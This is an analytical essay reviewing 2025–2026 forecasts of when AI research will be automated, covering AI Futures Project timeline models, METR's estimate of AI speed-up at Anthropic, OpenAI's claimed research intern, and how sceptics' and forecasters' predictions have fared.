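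The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Their August method shows how much such dates depend on a few guesses. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the part above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

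months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the finish. Changing one guess at a time gives:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, the top of the range in METR's latest trial | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's guess | 5 months | May 2028 |
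| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 5 months | September 2027 |

Nobody can yet say with confidence which of these uplifts is right, and the answer moves the date by 20 months.

The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. "Superhuman" here means, roughly, that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

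METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their minds most. They took it to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, AI's contribution to research speed had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027. This was reasonable to try, but the figure had been so unlikely under the model that it was also a reason to suspect the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

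The 1.7 figure is also less certain than the dates based on it suggest. If Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of only 1.4, which is METR's figure with other developers' models included, and AI had caused 80% of the rise, then AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.3. That would have been much less surprising under the paper's model.

### OpenAI's intern and the deadlines in 2028

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had one, "according to our measurements". OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that are a few days long, under human direction.

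The announcement cites increases in agent use, code and experiments, and success rates that had generally improved since January, but it gives no score against a pass mark. The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome OpenAI's classifier labeled uncertain. The Rundown AI points out that the most quoted figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counts people in supporting roles as "researchers". Kahn also reported that OpenAI measured the achievement by its own metrics.

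Whether OpenAI met its date depends largely on what "can" means. A system that sometimes finishes a three-day task meets the definition, and METR's newest results make it quite believable that OpenAI's models do. But people still often had to step in, and agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks delegated to them. Someone who expected a reliable intern could fairly say OpenAI missed its date.

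The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, has the same problem. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, while Kahn describes one that can set its own research questions. A better version of today's agents might meet OpenAI's description, but Kahn's requires much of what agents lacked in the open-ended tests.

In *Import AI 455*, published in May 2026, Clark gave a 60% or higher chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He did not expect this in 2026, and it has not happened. He thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration on a smaller model. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on the smaller Luna is a step towards that, but it did not include pretraining.

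### Sceptics' dates

Sceptics have published fewer dated forecasts, perhaps because it is hard to predict when someone will find a missing idea. The clearest came from Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that an intern-like agent would take ten years. Eleven months later, OpenAI claimed to have built its intern, and by then Karpathy had changed his mind about automating research.

He set a higher standard for an AI intern than OpenAI did, since he expected it to learn on the job as a new employee does. His ten-year forecast could still prove right by that standard, but the assumption that agents would be of limited use until then was wrong. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work as humans do. That forecast could also still prove right, but he no longer thinks automating AI research has to wait for that kind of learning.

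Milder sceptics did badly over a few months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published in spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd asked whether Anthropic's latest models marked the start of an acceleration. He estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2, too little to explain the models, and thought a fluke or an unusually large training run more likely. If METR's later guess is right, the speed-up was either bigger than he thought or about to grow very quickly. Todd had left room for this, expecting an intelligence explosion in three or four years if trends continued and in one or two if they sped up.

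Some sceptical predictions have held. Collaborators of Kirgis and colleagues thought reviewers would probably reject the agents' papers, and the reviewers did, though the agents handled the engineering better than most of the collaborators had expected. In September, people were still setting OpenAI's research priorities, as anyone who thinks research taste is the hard part would have predicted.

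### What experts disagree about

At their July 2025 workshop, Toner and colleagues found no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. They warned that new data might not settle the question, because people who expect different outcomes make different assumptions about how AI research works.

That warning, also a forecast, has held up well. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the kind of evidence the workshop had asked for. It led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecast dates forward to 2027. It also led Cotra to write that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The same public data looked to nostalgebraist like a late gain from reinforcement learning. Davidson took the report seriously but remained unsure whether there would be an intelligence explosion.

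Survey opinion on an intelligence explosion has barely changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument for it about an even chance of being broadly correct, but put only a 20% chance on explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

Interviews can bring out the assumptions behind such numbers. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to discuss automated AI research, and 25 agreed. Seven were found through a literature search, eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviewers also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with their views. This is a good way to collect arguments, but the number of participants who held a view would be weak evidence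 of how common it is in the field.

The summary of METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, suggests that if recent trends continue, agents may take "under a decade" to match researchers on hard projects that last months. That now looks cautious for work with a clear score. If agents can do a 40-hour task and the length of task they can do doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach 500 hours, or about three months of work, in roughly 13 months. They could take much longer to match researchers on projects without a clear score.

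The forecasters who publish most often are also less independent than they look. Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast uplift is growing. Todd relied on Greenblatt's estimate and checked it with the AI Futures team. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her November post. When they all move their dates in the same month after reading the same report, their changes are closer to one independent update than to four.

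### Which way the errors have run

Of the forecasts that events have already tested, more have been too late than too early, and the late ones have missed by more. The survey's forecast for mathematics was about 20 years too late, and Karpathy changed his mind within months. *AI 2027* was too early about its first year, but only by months. The team then overcorrected, and spent 2026 moving its dates earlier again.

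This count favours people who expect AI research to be automated soon, because when progress is fast, forecasts that were too late are proved wrong before those that were too early. A forecast of 2050 is proved wrong as soon as automation happens, whereas a forecast of 2027 can't be shown to be too early until that year is over.

The forecasts that have been tested are also mostly about single tasks, and AI can learn to do a task with a checkable answer decades earlier than forecast without being able to do the rest of the job. Nobody was asked in 2023 when a model would first choose a research programme that turned out well, and it would be hard to tell whether one has.

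Deliberate slowdowns may make some of the forecasts harder to test. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as they technically can. OpenAI already went slower than that for two weeks in the summer, when it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models after a security incident. If companies or governments hold back for longer, a missed date in 2027 will not show that the forecast was wrong.

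Even a clear result will be only modest evidence for one forecaster over another. Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Suppose a sceptic gives 30%. If it happens, the result favours Clark by two to one, and if it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by 70 to 40. Someone who had trusted the two equally would end up about two-thirds confident in whichever one the result favoured.
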